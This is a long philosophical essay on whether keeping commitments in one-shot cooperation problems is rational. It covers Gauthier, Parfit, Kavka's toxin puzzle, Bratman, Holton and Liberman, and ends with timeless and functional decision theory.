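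The formula also leaves out meetings in which only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other, so that one cooperates and the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added this accidental exploitation to the model. Including it need not count against Gauthier. Suppose that constrained maximizers recognise each other 80% of the time, each independently of the other, so that *p* is 0.64. With the payoffs just used and an evenly divided population, Gauthier's formula allows them to be exploited by up to 21% of the cheats they meet. Counting one-sided recognition raises that limit to almost 27%, because the two players in such a meeting get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, which is more than the 1/3 each would have got from mutual defection.

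Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other. He suggested instead that being able to promise sincerely brings benefits that outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken undetected. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, finished in 1994, Parfit asks what these benefits could be if insincere promises work just as well. The benefits of a good conscience and peace of mind seem to him too small to support the theory.

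### When the others are choosing too

Gauthier treats *r* as a fact about the world. His agent chooses a disposition while "taking others' dispositions as fixed". Franssen objects that this assumption suits a single reasoner joining a population of people who simply follow rules, but not two reasoners who meet before either has chosen a disposition. In that case, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

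The worked example shows the difficulty. Let Ada and Ben each choose a disposition, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.2. Multiplied by fifteen to clear the fractions, their expected payoffs are:

| | Ben is constrained | Ben is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is constrained | 8, 8 | 4, 7 |
| Ada is straightforward | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

The choice between dispositions is a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. If Ben chooses constraint, Ada does best to choose it too, and if he doesn't, she does best not to. She should therefore choose it only if she thinks it sufficiently likely that he will, and here the threshold is one half. Choosing between dispositions instead of acts removes the temptation to cheat, but Ada still can't be sure that Ben will choose constraint.

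In larger groups, even perfect transparency may not give everyone a reason to cooperate. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (1993) describes a dilemma with three players, Row, Column and Level, in which each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Row and Column know that Level is a straightforward maximizer, but they still cooperate, because they get 3 each if they cooperate without Level and only 2 if everybody defects. Level benefits from their cooperation without contributing, and would only lose by becoming a cooperator. Row would not gain by copying Level, because if Row also became a straightforward maximizer, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating alone and would defect, leaving Row with 2. The example contradicts Gauthier's assumption that cooperative arrangements collapse if they fail to exclude straightforward maximizers.

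Heath adds that, besides being good at reading each other, Ada and Ben must each know how good the other is, know that the other knows this, and so on. Otherwise Ada cannot work out how Ben will respond to the disposition she chooses.

Gauthier also does not explain how anyone would acquire the disposition. Heath complains that the theory is entirely prescriptive and specifies no mechanism. The omission matters because the possible mechanisms are so different. An upbringing might produce constrained maximizers, but a child does not choose her upbringing by calculating its benefits. A drug might also produce them, but taking it would obviously be self-modification. If Ada can acquire the disposition just by deciding to have it, she needs some assurance that she won't decide to drop it once Ben has cooperated. How an agent could acquire the disposition also depends on what it consists in, which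 Duncan MacIntosh has questioned.

Heath's own model avoids the problem by spreading the interaction over many stages. An ordinary maximizer then cooperates as long as defecting would make others less likely to cooperate with him later. He needs no new disposition, but he has no reason to cooperate when nobody will find out or when he is about to leave for good.

### Whether the act is rational too

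Suppose Ada has somehow become a constrained maximizer, and Ben has seen this and cooperated. She can now defect and get 5, or cooperate and get 3. Gauthier held in 1986 that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, her choices must be rational too. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle, since the act inherits its rationality from the disposition behind it.

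Parfit rejects the principle that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The standard theory of self-interest judges each act by its expected results for the agent, so becoming trustworthy can be rational even if keeping a particular promise is not. Parfit sees no contradiction in this, because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts. He calls such cases "rational irrationality". Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) similarly say that it can be rational to become disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though taking one box is irrational.

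Parfit's best-known case adapts one from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit says that it was rational to take the drug but surely not to burn the manuscripts.

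Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are useful, since they convince the robber that threats won't work, and are therefore rational on anybody's theory. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man swallow the drug and already knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's principle it is still rational because it comes from a disposition that benefits the man.

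Gauthier accepted some odd results. He suggested that ordinary ideas about rationality are sometimes mistaken and that he and Parfit were both using "rational" as a technical term. Parfit replied that he meant the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier's conclusion would be trivial if Gauthier were merely stipulating a new meaning.

Another of Parfit's stories forced Gauthier to change his view. Two men live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and makes himself into someone who carries out his threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other makes himself into someone who ignores threats, so that threatening him will be pointless. One day the man with the bomb has a lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that the second man acts rationally if he refuses and dies, because the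 man had good reason to acquire his disposition.

Gauthier later weakened his claim, saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit responds by adding to the story. The second man would have died some time ago without his disposition, so acquiring it did make his life go better. A rescue party has also just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Gauthier's revised view still implies that the man should refuse and die, which Parfit finds absurd.

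Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting. But then his theory could no longer show that it is rational for Hume's second farmer to return his neighbour's help, which is the case he most wanted it to cover. The farmer benefits from being trustworthy while his neighbour is deciding whether to help. Once the neighbour has helped, if nobody else is deciding whether to trust the farmer, the disposition only loses him a day's work, and he would be best off without it until the harvest is over.

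The claim that a truly trustworthy person is unable to break her word doesn't help either. If the man on the island cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut, his inability may excuse him, but it doesn't make his refusal rational.

Parfit also reports an objection by Shelly Kagan to an early version of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier started from the standard theory of self-interest and argued that people would be better off believing his theory instead, and that the standard theory therefore supports the change. Kagan replied that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict, and if the standard theory is false, its support is worthless. A belief can be useful without being true, and Gauthier conceded that a demon could reward people for false beliefs about rationality.

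Darwall thinks the disagreement is about where a theory of rationality should begin. Parfit begins with an aim, that one's life go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so the best disposition may not produce the best acts. The Inheritance Principle makes more sense if one begins with an ideal of the rational person and defines rational acts as the ones such a person would choose. But Darwall sees a tension within Gauthier's own view, because Gauthier defends the constrained disposition on the ground that it maximises utility, and a critic can apply the same standard directly to the act.

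If Parfit is right, when the time comes Ada must either do something she considers irrational or hold a false belief about what is rational. Parfit thinks people can acquire such dispositions, though they may need drugs or hypnosis. But if Ada is inclined to reflect, she may realize that her useful belief is false just when Ben is relying on it.

### Gauthier's second attempt

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) rebuilt the argument around what a person can sincerely intend. He retells Hume's story with a farmer who will sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida. The farmer has no reputation to protect and doesn't care about his neighbour. He is a poor liar and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will get him help. But he cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return the help if he expects to have sufficient reason not to.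 If only future consequences give him reasons to act, he will harvest alone.

The farmer's best outcome would be to give a sincere assurance and then break it. He could do each of these things, but he cannot choose them together, because choosing to give a sincere assurance includes intending to honour it. The best course of action he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier takes this to be the farmer's reason for helping when the time comes.

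A defender of rational irrationality would answer that the farmer should convince himself that honouring the assurance is rational, although it isn't. Gauthier thinks this answer depends on a mistaken comparison between action and belief. Beliefs must be judged by whether they are true, however useful a false one might be. The defender supposes that each act must similarly be judged by its own success, meaning its contribution to the agent's life from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this standard. He would judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on the agent's life, counting both the acts they lead to and the acts they make possible. An act is rational if a way of deliberating that passes this test supports it.

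Gauthier grants that the objector's position is consistent and does not claim to have refuted it. He argues instead that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating, and that an account without this defect is available. Parfit's answer to this kind of complaint was that a theory isn't false because following it can be a disadvantage, just as a crazy way of reasoning doesn't become sound because someone pays people to reason that way.

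On the new account, an agent should keep a commitment if she expects to do better by keeping it than she would have done had she never made it. Gauthier applies the same test to Kavka's toxin puzzle, about intending to drink something unpleasant. In Ada and Ben's game, a promise that secures mutual cooperation always passes, because Ada gets 3 by keeping it and would have got 1 without it. The 5 she could get by cheating isn't part of the comparison.

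This test rules out most threats. Suppose two farmers share a lane, and one threatens to let it fall into disrepair unless the other helps maintain it. If the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him with a ruined lane, whereas without the threat he would at least have had a lane he maintained alone. Gauthier now withdrew the defence of nuclear deterrence he had made in earlier articles.

The test also rules out some promises that both parties would welcome. In an example of Gauthier's, a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has a 0.8 chance of getting 8, but with bad luck he gets 0. Promising to return his neighbour's help and always doing so therefore gives him an expected 6.4, which is better than harvesting alone. But if his luck is bad, he will be worse off keeping the promise than if he had never made it, so under the new test he should break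 it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns his help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if neither helps. Since the farmer would return the help only when lucky, the neighbour can expect only 8 from helping, so he declines.

Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to a policy the farmer adopts. After four lucky harvests, a farmer whose policy is to return help is 12 better off than he would have been alone. He can keep his promise in a bad year, lose 5, and still be glad he adopted the policy. A policy of making threats can pass the test in the same way, unless it includes what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

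Past benefits therefore count again, which brings back Parfit's problem. The disposition of the man on the island once saved his life, so he is better off for having had it, even if he now refuses to hand over the coconut and dies. Refusing is therefore still rational by this test. Gauthier concedes that an agent's expectations change over time, and that no account of her reasons can ensure that her life goes best as judged from every point in it.

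### What the other party responds to

Some of Parfit's examples are more relevant to cooperation than others. The robber leaves because the man is insane, and would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned. The neighbour in Hume's story helps only because he expects the farmer to help him in return, which is the act the farmer will later find burdensome. So one can accept that burning the manuscripts is irrational and still think that returning the help is rational.

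*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a later post by Richard Chappell on the forum LessWrong, defends Parfit's side against a view held by many of the forum's members, that a rational agent should act on whatever dispositions she would wish to have. Chappell's first counterexample is a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. People would be better off irrational in such a world, but he argues that this wouldn't make their irrational choices reasonable. He adds that in Newcomb's problem, someone who takes both boxes envies the other player's disposition, not the other player's choice. She wishes she had that disposition, so that the million would be there, and could then surprise everyone by taking both boxes.

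One commenter replied that the demon is irrelevant because it responds to how an agent thinks, while the decision theories that interested the forum are meant for situations in which the world responds to what she would do. This reply answers the demon example and probably the drugged man, but not Chappell's other example, a version of the island story. In it, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and Tom, who carries out every threat he makes, threatens him by mistake. Tom does respond to what Joe would do, since he normally leaves Joe alone because Joe would not give in. But when Tom makes his mistake, Joe still refuses and is killed.

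Anyone who accepts Gauthier's second step must still say which dispositions it covers. If an act were rational whenever it would have been rational to acquire a disposition to perform it, a farmer would owe a day's work to every neighbour he could have made a good bargain with, including those who never helped him. Restricting the step to dispositions people actually have avoids this, but it leaves a gap in *Morals by Agreement*, because the moral rules Gauthier defends there are the terms rational people would have agreed on, and most people have never negotiated them.

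## Keeping an intention by not reconsidering it, from Kavka to Holton

Gauthier's second attempt depended on what a person can sincerely intend. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had isolated that question in January 1983 with a story in which someone pays for an intention and nothing else.

### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka imagines an eccentric billionaire who shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon, and he can tell whether she has the intention. He stresses that she need not drink anything, since the money will be in her account hours before the time for drinking. Somers (2010), in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, quotes Kavka's terms at length.

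She would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, so if drinking were the condition, she would drink. Intending to drink looks even easier. But by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. She will then have good reason to pour the toxin away, and she can foresee this tonight. If she expects to pour it away, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink it. The offer rules out workarounds such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

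Beddor (2019), in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, sets out two explanations of her difficulty. Kavka's is that an intention is a disposition to act for reasons, and she knows she will have no reason to drink. The other is that nobody can intend to do something without believing there is some chance of doing it, and if she is sure she will be rational tomorrow, she is sure she won't drink. Both support the principle that it is irrational to intend an act if one can know beforehand that the act will be irrational.

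Beddor tests the principle with a second billionaire, who pays the agent for drinking the poison rather than for intending to drink it, but erases her memory of the offer before she can drink. Tomorrow she will find a vial of poison on her doorstep and see no reason to drink it. Although drinking it would make her rich, Beddor thinks she still cannot rationally intend tonight to do so, because an intention has to rest on reasons she will still have in mind when she acts.

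With smaller stakes, the difficulty seems to disappear. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2002) borrows Howard Sobel's example of offering someone a nickel, paid at once, for intending to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. Mintoff thinks it uncontroversial that a rational agent could form this intention and take the nickel. Yet handing over the pencil, like drinking the toxin, is a bother, if a slight one, and earns nothing. If Mintoff is right, either the argument that the toxin cannot be intended is wrong, or the nickel gives people a reason that the million does not.

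### From the toxin to the promise

Gauthier's retiring farmer is in a similar position to the woman with the vial, because he gets his neighbour's help before he has to return it. If Ben moves first and can read Ada's intentions, Ada also gets her benefit before she acts.

But pouring the toxin down the sink harms nobody, whereas Ben drops from 3 to 0 if Ada defects. The billionaire is also certain to pay, while Ada may have to act without knowing whether Ben will do his part. Toxin offers are rare, but people make agreements every day and can form habits about keeping them.

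Mintoff imagines paying someone thirty dollars in advance to mow his lawn for ten weeks while he is away. People accept such offers and then mow the lawn, and hardly anyone would call them irrational. Mintoff thinks the mower needs only a resolute decision, which he could still revoke if he found a reason to. The toxin would require an irrevocable decision, because by morning the woman has a reason to change her mind. But the mower also has his money before he starts. If already having the money is a reason to reconsider drinking the toxin, it should also be a reason to reconsider mowing the lawn. Mintoff's contrast depends on the judgement that the mower is not irrational, and the payoffs don't explain why he isn't.

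Sobel thought that some agents might be able to make irrevocable decisions by sheer will. Mintoff replies that carrying out such a decision is not an intentional act, so it is neither rational nor irrational. Such a decision would bind Ada, but it would serve her badly, since she could not release herself if she learned that Ben was a cheat.

### Bratman on leaving plans alone

Michael Bratman's theory of intention describes a weaker form of commitment than physical restraint. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything when the time comes. One reason is that they are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also need to coordinate. Bratman's plan to fly home on Sunday lets him arrange a ride to the airport and lets his wife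 arrange to meet him. He would lose both benefits if he kept asking himself whether to fly on Sunday, so intentions have to be resistant to reconsideration.

People rarely decide whether to reconsider a plan. Someone who arrives at the theatre and finds that tickets cost more than expected either goes in or reconsiders, mostly out of habit. Bratman therefore assesses the habit. If it serves the person's rational desires well enough in the long run, it is reasonable for her not to reconsider a particular plan, even if she would reasonably have changed it had she reconsidered.

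Suppose that reopening a plan takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 1, and that one time in ten it turns up an improvement worth 5. The average gain from reopening is then 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1, so a habit of leaving such plans alone is better. On Bratman's account, it is reasonable to leave the plan alone even on the one occasion in ten when reopening it would have left the person 4 better off.

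He applies this only to people who don't deliberate. Otherwise he would face the charge of "rule-worship" that J. J. C. Smart brought against utilitarians who would follow a generally useful rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good.

A habit of not reconsidering, if meant to save effort, would still let Ada reopen the question, because her calculation is a single subtraction and defecting gains her 2 every time. Coordination matters more, because Ben's cooperation depends on what he expects her to do. But once he has cooperated, she no longer needs to coordinate with him.

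Bratman later added the no-regret condition. Roughly, an agent should stick to an intention under temptation if, when the plan is over, she would be glad to have stuck to it and would regret having given it up. Someone who has resolved to stop smoking passes this test when a friend offers her a cigarette. The woman with the toxin fails it, because she would be ill with a million dollars already in the bank and would wish she had poured the toxin away. Gauthier's farmer also fails, because once in Florida he would have no reason to regret avoiding a day's work. The condition protects people from temporary desires, but Ada's preference for 5 over 3 isn't temporary.

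### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen went further. In his theory of resolute choice, as *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) summarizes it, an agent commits herself to the plan that seems best at the outset and follows it even if it later stops seeming best. Compared as whole plans, taking the million and drinking the toxin is far better than getting nothing and staying well, so a resolute chooser drinks. Likewise, a resolute Ada cooperates, because a plan that gets her 3 is better than one that gets her 1.

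Bratman sees McClennen's account as his own two-level test without the restriction to people who don't deliberate. McClennen's chooser carries on even if she has stopped to think and knows she would gain by changing course. Bratman thinks this is wrong for reflective people, but he conjectures that the unrestricted test may suit AI researchers designing the overall architecture of a planner with limited resources. A designer wants to know which way of choosing will serve the planner best over its working life, and need not ask whether each resulting act is rational.

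The agent herself still faces Parfit's objection to Gauthier. She can see that it was best to be someone who would drink, and still ask why she should drink now. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best action in Kavka's story, and concluded that the action it picked was irrational and the model therefore useless to a rational player.

### Mintoff's agreement-keepers

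In his doctoral thesis, *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), Mintoff tried to apply a theory of intention directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. His players first choose how they will respond to an agreement, and each then sees what the other has chosen. Each may then make a promise before they cooperate or defect.

The wording of the promise matters. If Ada simply promises to cooperate, Ben can exploit her. If each promises to cooperate provided the other does, both may wait for the other to go first. Mintoff's solution is a promise that refers to itself: "I will cooperate if and only if you make this same promise." An agreement-keeper cooperates after both have made it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used here, Ada gets:

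| | Ben always cooperates | Ben keeps agreements | Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada keeps agreements | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ada always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping agreements never does worse than the alternatives, and does better than all of them if Ben keeps agreements too. Mintoff's fourth disposition, cooperating only when there is no agreement, does no better than always cooperating. Ada therefore doesn't need to guess what Ben will choose, although she did when dispositions were only partly readable. But an agreement-keeper gets the 5 in the middle row by exploiting people who cooperate unconditionally. She makes them no promise and then defects, so she is not a reliable cooperator in the sense used here.

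Mintoff then argues that keeping the agreement is rational as well. He assumes that rationality never requires someone to do several things that cannot all be done. An agreement-keeper who believes that there is an agreement cannot defect. So if Ada ought to become an agreement-keeper and ought to believe the evidence that she and Ben have agreed, it cannot also be true that she ought to defect.

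Parfit would reject the assumption. If a man ought to take a drug that guaranteed he would burn his manuscripts, the same reasoning would make it rational for him to burn them. Mintoff was aware of the danger of proving too much. In a later article, Mintoff (1996) extended Bratman's theory to argue that it can be rational to act on a cooperative intention without it also being rational to drink the toxin or carry out an apocalyptic threat.

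The thesis also makes a less ambitious suggestion, which better describes how people keep promises. Critics said that an agreement could move Ada only as one more consideration to weigh against the extra 2. Mintoff replies that her belief that she has agreed can work the way Bratman thinks an intention does. It lasts, settles the question of whether to cooperate, and leads her to think about how to do so, so she never weighs the promise against the 2. Mintoff admits that this is true of only some people.

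### Holton on reopening and revising

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton (2003) asks whether leaving the question closed in this way is rational. He begins with resolutions, which are intentions that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. Revising a resolution means changing it, while reconsidering it means suspending it and becoming open to changing it. He compares reconsidering to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. People can also remind themselves of a resolution and the reasons for it without suspending it, which Holton calls rehearsal. Someone giving up cigarettes needs rehearsal because she has to notice when she is reaching for one.

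Holton's main claim, as stated in his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), is that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, decide that revising it would be rational, and then not revise it, but not irrational to keep it without reconsidering, even if reconsidering would have led one to think revision rational.

Holton needs the distinction to avoid what Bratman called bootstrapping. A young smoker who has resolved to stop today has reason to refuse this morning's cigarette. If she had resolved to stop next week instead, she could reasonably have smoked it. Her resolution alone seems to give her the reason to refuse, and if that were possible, people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by intending to do it. Holton answers that a resolution mainly gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the desire she resolved against prompts her to. If she reopens it anyway,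 her earlier resolution is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed.

Suppose a god punishes everybody who gets a long division right. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would mean learning to reason badly, or they could avoid doing long division, which would be inconvenient but not irrational. Holton's agent takes the second approach and keeps an intention by not reconsidering it, whereas McClennen's resolute chooser reconsiders and then disregards the conclusion.

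This also weakens the argument that nobody can rationally intend to drink the toxin. Holton accepts that one shouldn't form an intention if one believes one ought to reconsider and revise it later. He rejects the stronger principle that one shouldn't form an intention if one would revise it on reconsidering. His counterexample is a naval officer whose instruments show an attack coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The officer could wait, calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile. Expecting further attacks, the officer instead plans to launch a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment and turns to other things. The officer would change the plan after stopping to recalculate, but the plan is sensible because it makes recalculating unnecessary.

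Holton cites Walter Mischel's experiments with young children as evidence that people do keep resolutions by not reopening them. A child could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Children were worse at waiting when they could see the cookies, whether the one or the two. Many who succeeded covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Some also reminded themselves aloud from time to time that they were waiting for two.

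But their problem was different from Ada's. The sight of a cookie made one now seem better than two later, and a child who gave in would soon be sorry. Ada's judgement is not clouded, because 5 really is more than 3 and will still be more tomorrow. Liberman mentions Brian Hedden, who thinks rationality makes no demands that link one time to another, though other philosophers disagree. Hedden can still advise people not to reopen their intentions, because the urge to do so is often a sign of temptation and the earlier decision was probably sound. That can't be Ada's reason for leaving the question closed, because she would not get the answer wrong if she reopened it.

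Holton's defence of willpower is pragmatic and depends on people doing better when they don't reconsider their resolutions. He applies it to agreements in which one party must act first. He says rational agents should develop a tendency not to reconsider their resolutions to reciprocate, and should get others to recognise this tendency. People already teach children not to reconsider once they have promised something or knowingly led someone to rely on them.

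Holton is less sure about the toxin case. If the woman reconsiders after the money arrives, she should certainly change her mind, but it is harder to say whether she should reconsider. Her intention no longer has a purpose, which is normally a good reason to think again, but the desire to avoid illness is just what she resolved to resist. Holton doubts that people could have a useful habit for a situation that never arises. If a god gave the necessities of life only to those who intended to suffer for them afterwards, parents would instil the habit, and he thinks it would seem perfectly rational.

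### What Ada may ignore

Holton's distinction applies differently to Ada's two doubts. One is "If I defect now, I get 5 instead of 3." She already knew this when she made the promise, and it expresses the desire she resolved against. She can let the thought pass without asking what follows from it. If she does ask and concludes that she should defect, Holton's account can't help her, because she would have to act against her own conclusion to cooperate.

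News that Ben cheated the last two people who trusted him is new information about whether he will cooperate, and Ada made her promise believing that he would. Holton allows that someone can revise a resolution without being weak-willed if they come to think its basis was false. Beddor's argument explains why Ada shouldn't resolve in advance to ignore such news. Evidence against something she believes ought to make her less confident of it, and she already knows this, so if she intends to ignore the evidence, she intends to do something she can foresee will be irrational.

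A sensible resolution would therefore be conditional. If *p* is the chance that Ben cooperates, Ada expects 3*p* from cooperating, compared with the 1 that each would get if neither cooperated. She might resolve to cooperate as long as *p* is above one third, which is roughly what a constrained maximizer does. She would then still cooperate if news lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.6, but not if it lowered *p* to 0.2. To apply this rule she has to keep estimating *p*, but she doesn't have to compare the 3 she gets if both cooperate with the 5 she would get by defecting while Ben cooperates.

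The two doubts are harder to separate in practice. Holton adds that a new belief is no excuse if it is a rationalisation produced by the desire one resolved to resist. Someone who wants the 5 has a motive to think badly of Ben and may sincerely mistake temptation for prudence. When similar players move at the same time, their doubts are also correlated, so by not looking for reasons to defect, Ada avoids giving herself evidence that Ben will defect.

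### Liberman's objection

In a book of 2009, Holton analysed a resolution as a pair of intentions: one to do something, and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman argues that the second is as exposed to temptation as the first. Her argument relies on the principle that if someone seems to have a reason to pursue an end, and there is only one rational way to achieve it, she will seem to have an equally strong reason to take that way. For Ada, the argument would run:

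1. The extra 2 gives her an apparent reason to defect.
2. She can rationally defect only by intending to, so she seems to have a reason to intend it.
3. She can't rationally intend both to defect and to cooperate, so she seems to have a reason to give up her intention to cooperate.
4. She can't rationally give that up without reconsidering it, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider.
5. She can't rationally reconsider while intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to give up that second intention.
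6. She can't rationally give up the second intention without reconsidering it too.

The apparent reason is as strong at the sixth step as at the first. If Ada can muster willpower of strength 10 against a temptation of strength 20, a second intention backed by the same willpower still has to overcome the same temptation. Adding a third intention, not to reconsider the second, doesn't change this. Liberman accepts that people sometimes resist temptation, but denies that the second intention generally helps them do it.

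The best reply is that Ada might not keep reasoning, and the list describes only what she would conclude if she did. Holton points out that people have little control over whether a thought comes to them but a good deal over whether they develop it. Someone told not to think of the number two will fail at once, but can easily obey an instruction not to work out a long multiplication. Similarly, Ada may be unable to avoid noticing the 5 and still not go on to ask what she should intend. In his earlier paper, Holton also attributed non-reconsideration to deeply ingrained habits. Ada can rationally act against a habit without first giving it up, so the fifth step has nothing to apply to.

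This reply limits what a resolution can do. If Ada already has the habit, the objection doesn't apply to her. If she lacks it and hopes to secure her cooperation by resolving now not to think again, Liberman seems right that the extra resolve adds nothing. Holton himself says that once someone is deciding whether to reconsider, it is too late, because she is already reconsidering.

Liberman's own proposal is to replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People can rationally act against a desire, so the fifth step fails here too. However, if Ada's desire to stick to her intentions outweighs the extra 2, she no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it doesn't, something else must keep her from defecting. Mintoff raises a further difficulty for anyone who simply values steadfastness. A driver who has chosen one of two equally good roads, and then hears that the other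 has become slightly faster, ought to switch if switching has no downside. But a driver who prized sticking to decisions would stay on the slower road.

### Agents for whom thinking is free

Bratman's first reason for leaving plans alone would not apply to an agent that lost nothing by deliberating. In the earlier example, such an agent would gain 0.5 on average by reopening a plan, so it should always reopen. Bratman's second reason would still apply, because other agents would still have to rely on the agent. If they could recognise a habit of not reopening agreements, the agent would get 3 with the habit and 1 without it, so it has good reason to want the habit.

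The agent could have the habit only if its deliberation is optional. In his long multiplication example, Holton makes an exception for people so good at arithmetic that the answer jumps out at them. An agent that immediately saw every implication of its payoffs would always be in their position. It could not leave the question closed, because it would already have the answer, so it could cooperate only in the way that Holton calls irrational. Holton indirectly concedes this in his lecture notes, where he asks whether his distinction makes rationality too fragile and answers that it doesn't if reconsideration is "an involved business".

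The case for defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is simple, even for people. They may be able to keep an intention to cooperate because they can notice that a payoff of 5 is more than 3 without reconsidering what to do. An agent built to take whichever act it currently values most cannot do this, because noticing which act it values most settles its choice. An agent that controls what it thinks about could use Holton's method, even if thinking took it no effort, provided it automatically skipped the question of what to do. If it had to work out each time whether skipping was worthwhile, it would find that it was not, because Ben's cooperation would already be secured. Whether installing the automatic skip would count as self-modification is a separate question.

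Agents who can refrain from reconsidering an intention to cooperate protect it from doubts about their own reasons. This habit gives them no grounds for trusting a partner, and it benefits them only if partners can tell that they have it. It also requires an earlier decision to keep. Holton notes that in Newcomb's problem the agent has usually made no commitment before she meets the boxes. He asks whether people who had committed themselves to taking one box would be irrational not to reconsider when the time came, and leaves the question open.

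## Decision theories meant to make precommitment unnecessary, from 2009

Holton's agent keeps her word by not reconsidering an earlier decision. Since 2009, a group of writers connected with the forum LessWrong have argued that an agent with a better decision theory doesn't need an earlier decision to rely on. She can reconsider at the last moment whether to cooperate and still conclude that she should. If they are right, she doesn't need to suppress doubts or modify herself in order to cooperate.

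### Parfit's hitchhiker

One of the main test cases for these theories comes from Parfit. A driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers to take her to town if she pays him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay once they are there, but he is good at telling whether she will, and he leaves without her if he thinks she won't. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value her survival at $1,000,000 and make the driver's predictions 99% accurate.

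Let *a* be the probability that he predicts correctly. If she is someone who pays, he rescues her when he is right. If she isn't, he rescues her only by mistake, and she keeps her $1,000. Her expected payoffs are:

- Payer: *a* × $999,000
- Non-payer: (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000

Being a payer is better when the driver's accuracy, *a*, is above about 0.5003. If the driver is 99% accurate, a payer's expected payoff is $989,010 and a non-payer's is $10,000.

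A follower of CDT can accept all this, just as she could accept Gauthier's argument for acquiring a disposition. The disagreement is about whether the woman should pay once she is in town. A follower of CDT keeps the money, because she is now safe whatever she does. A follower of EDT keeps it too. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is good news about what the box contains, but the hitchhiker can already see that she is in town, so she would learn from paying only that she will be $1,000 poorer. If either woman knows how she will reason in town, she can't honestly tell the driver that she will pay, and he leaves her in the desert.

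The same thing happens to Ada if she follows EDT. She cooperates with a sufficiently similar Ben when they choose at the same time, but if Ben moves first and she sees him cooperate, she defects. Suppose he predicts her reply with accuracy *a*, and cooperates only if he expects her to do the same. If her policy is to return cooperation, she gets 3 when he is right and 1 when he is wrong, or 1 + 2*a* on average. If her policy is to defect, she gets 5 when he is wrong and 1 when he is right, or 5 − 4*a*. Returning cooperation is better when *a* is above two thirds. The hitchhiker's threshold is lower because she values her life far more than the fare.

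### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, discussed a "timeless" decision theory there before publishing a full account in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). The paper treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation. The agent chooses as if she were determining that output wherever the computation runs. Yudkowsky and Soares later illustrated the idea with two calculators doing the same sum, much like Hofstadter's two schoolchildren. It makes little sense to imagine one working calculator showing a different total while the other's total stays the same. Similarly, an agent who imagines herself defecting should imagine an exact twin defecting too. Yudkowsky presents the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

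The theory ignores some correlations between choices and outcomes. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum slightly lowers the risk of death, with or without the gene. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Chewers still die more often overall, because most of them are carriers. A naive follower of EDT would avoid gum, since chewing it is evidence of having the gene. A timeless agent chews it, because the gene neither carries out the same reasoning as she does nor predicts the result.

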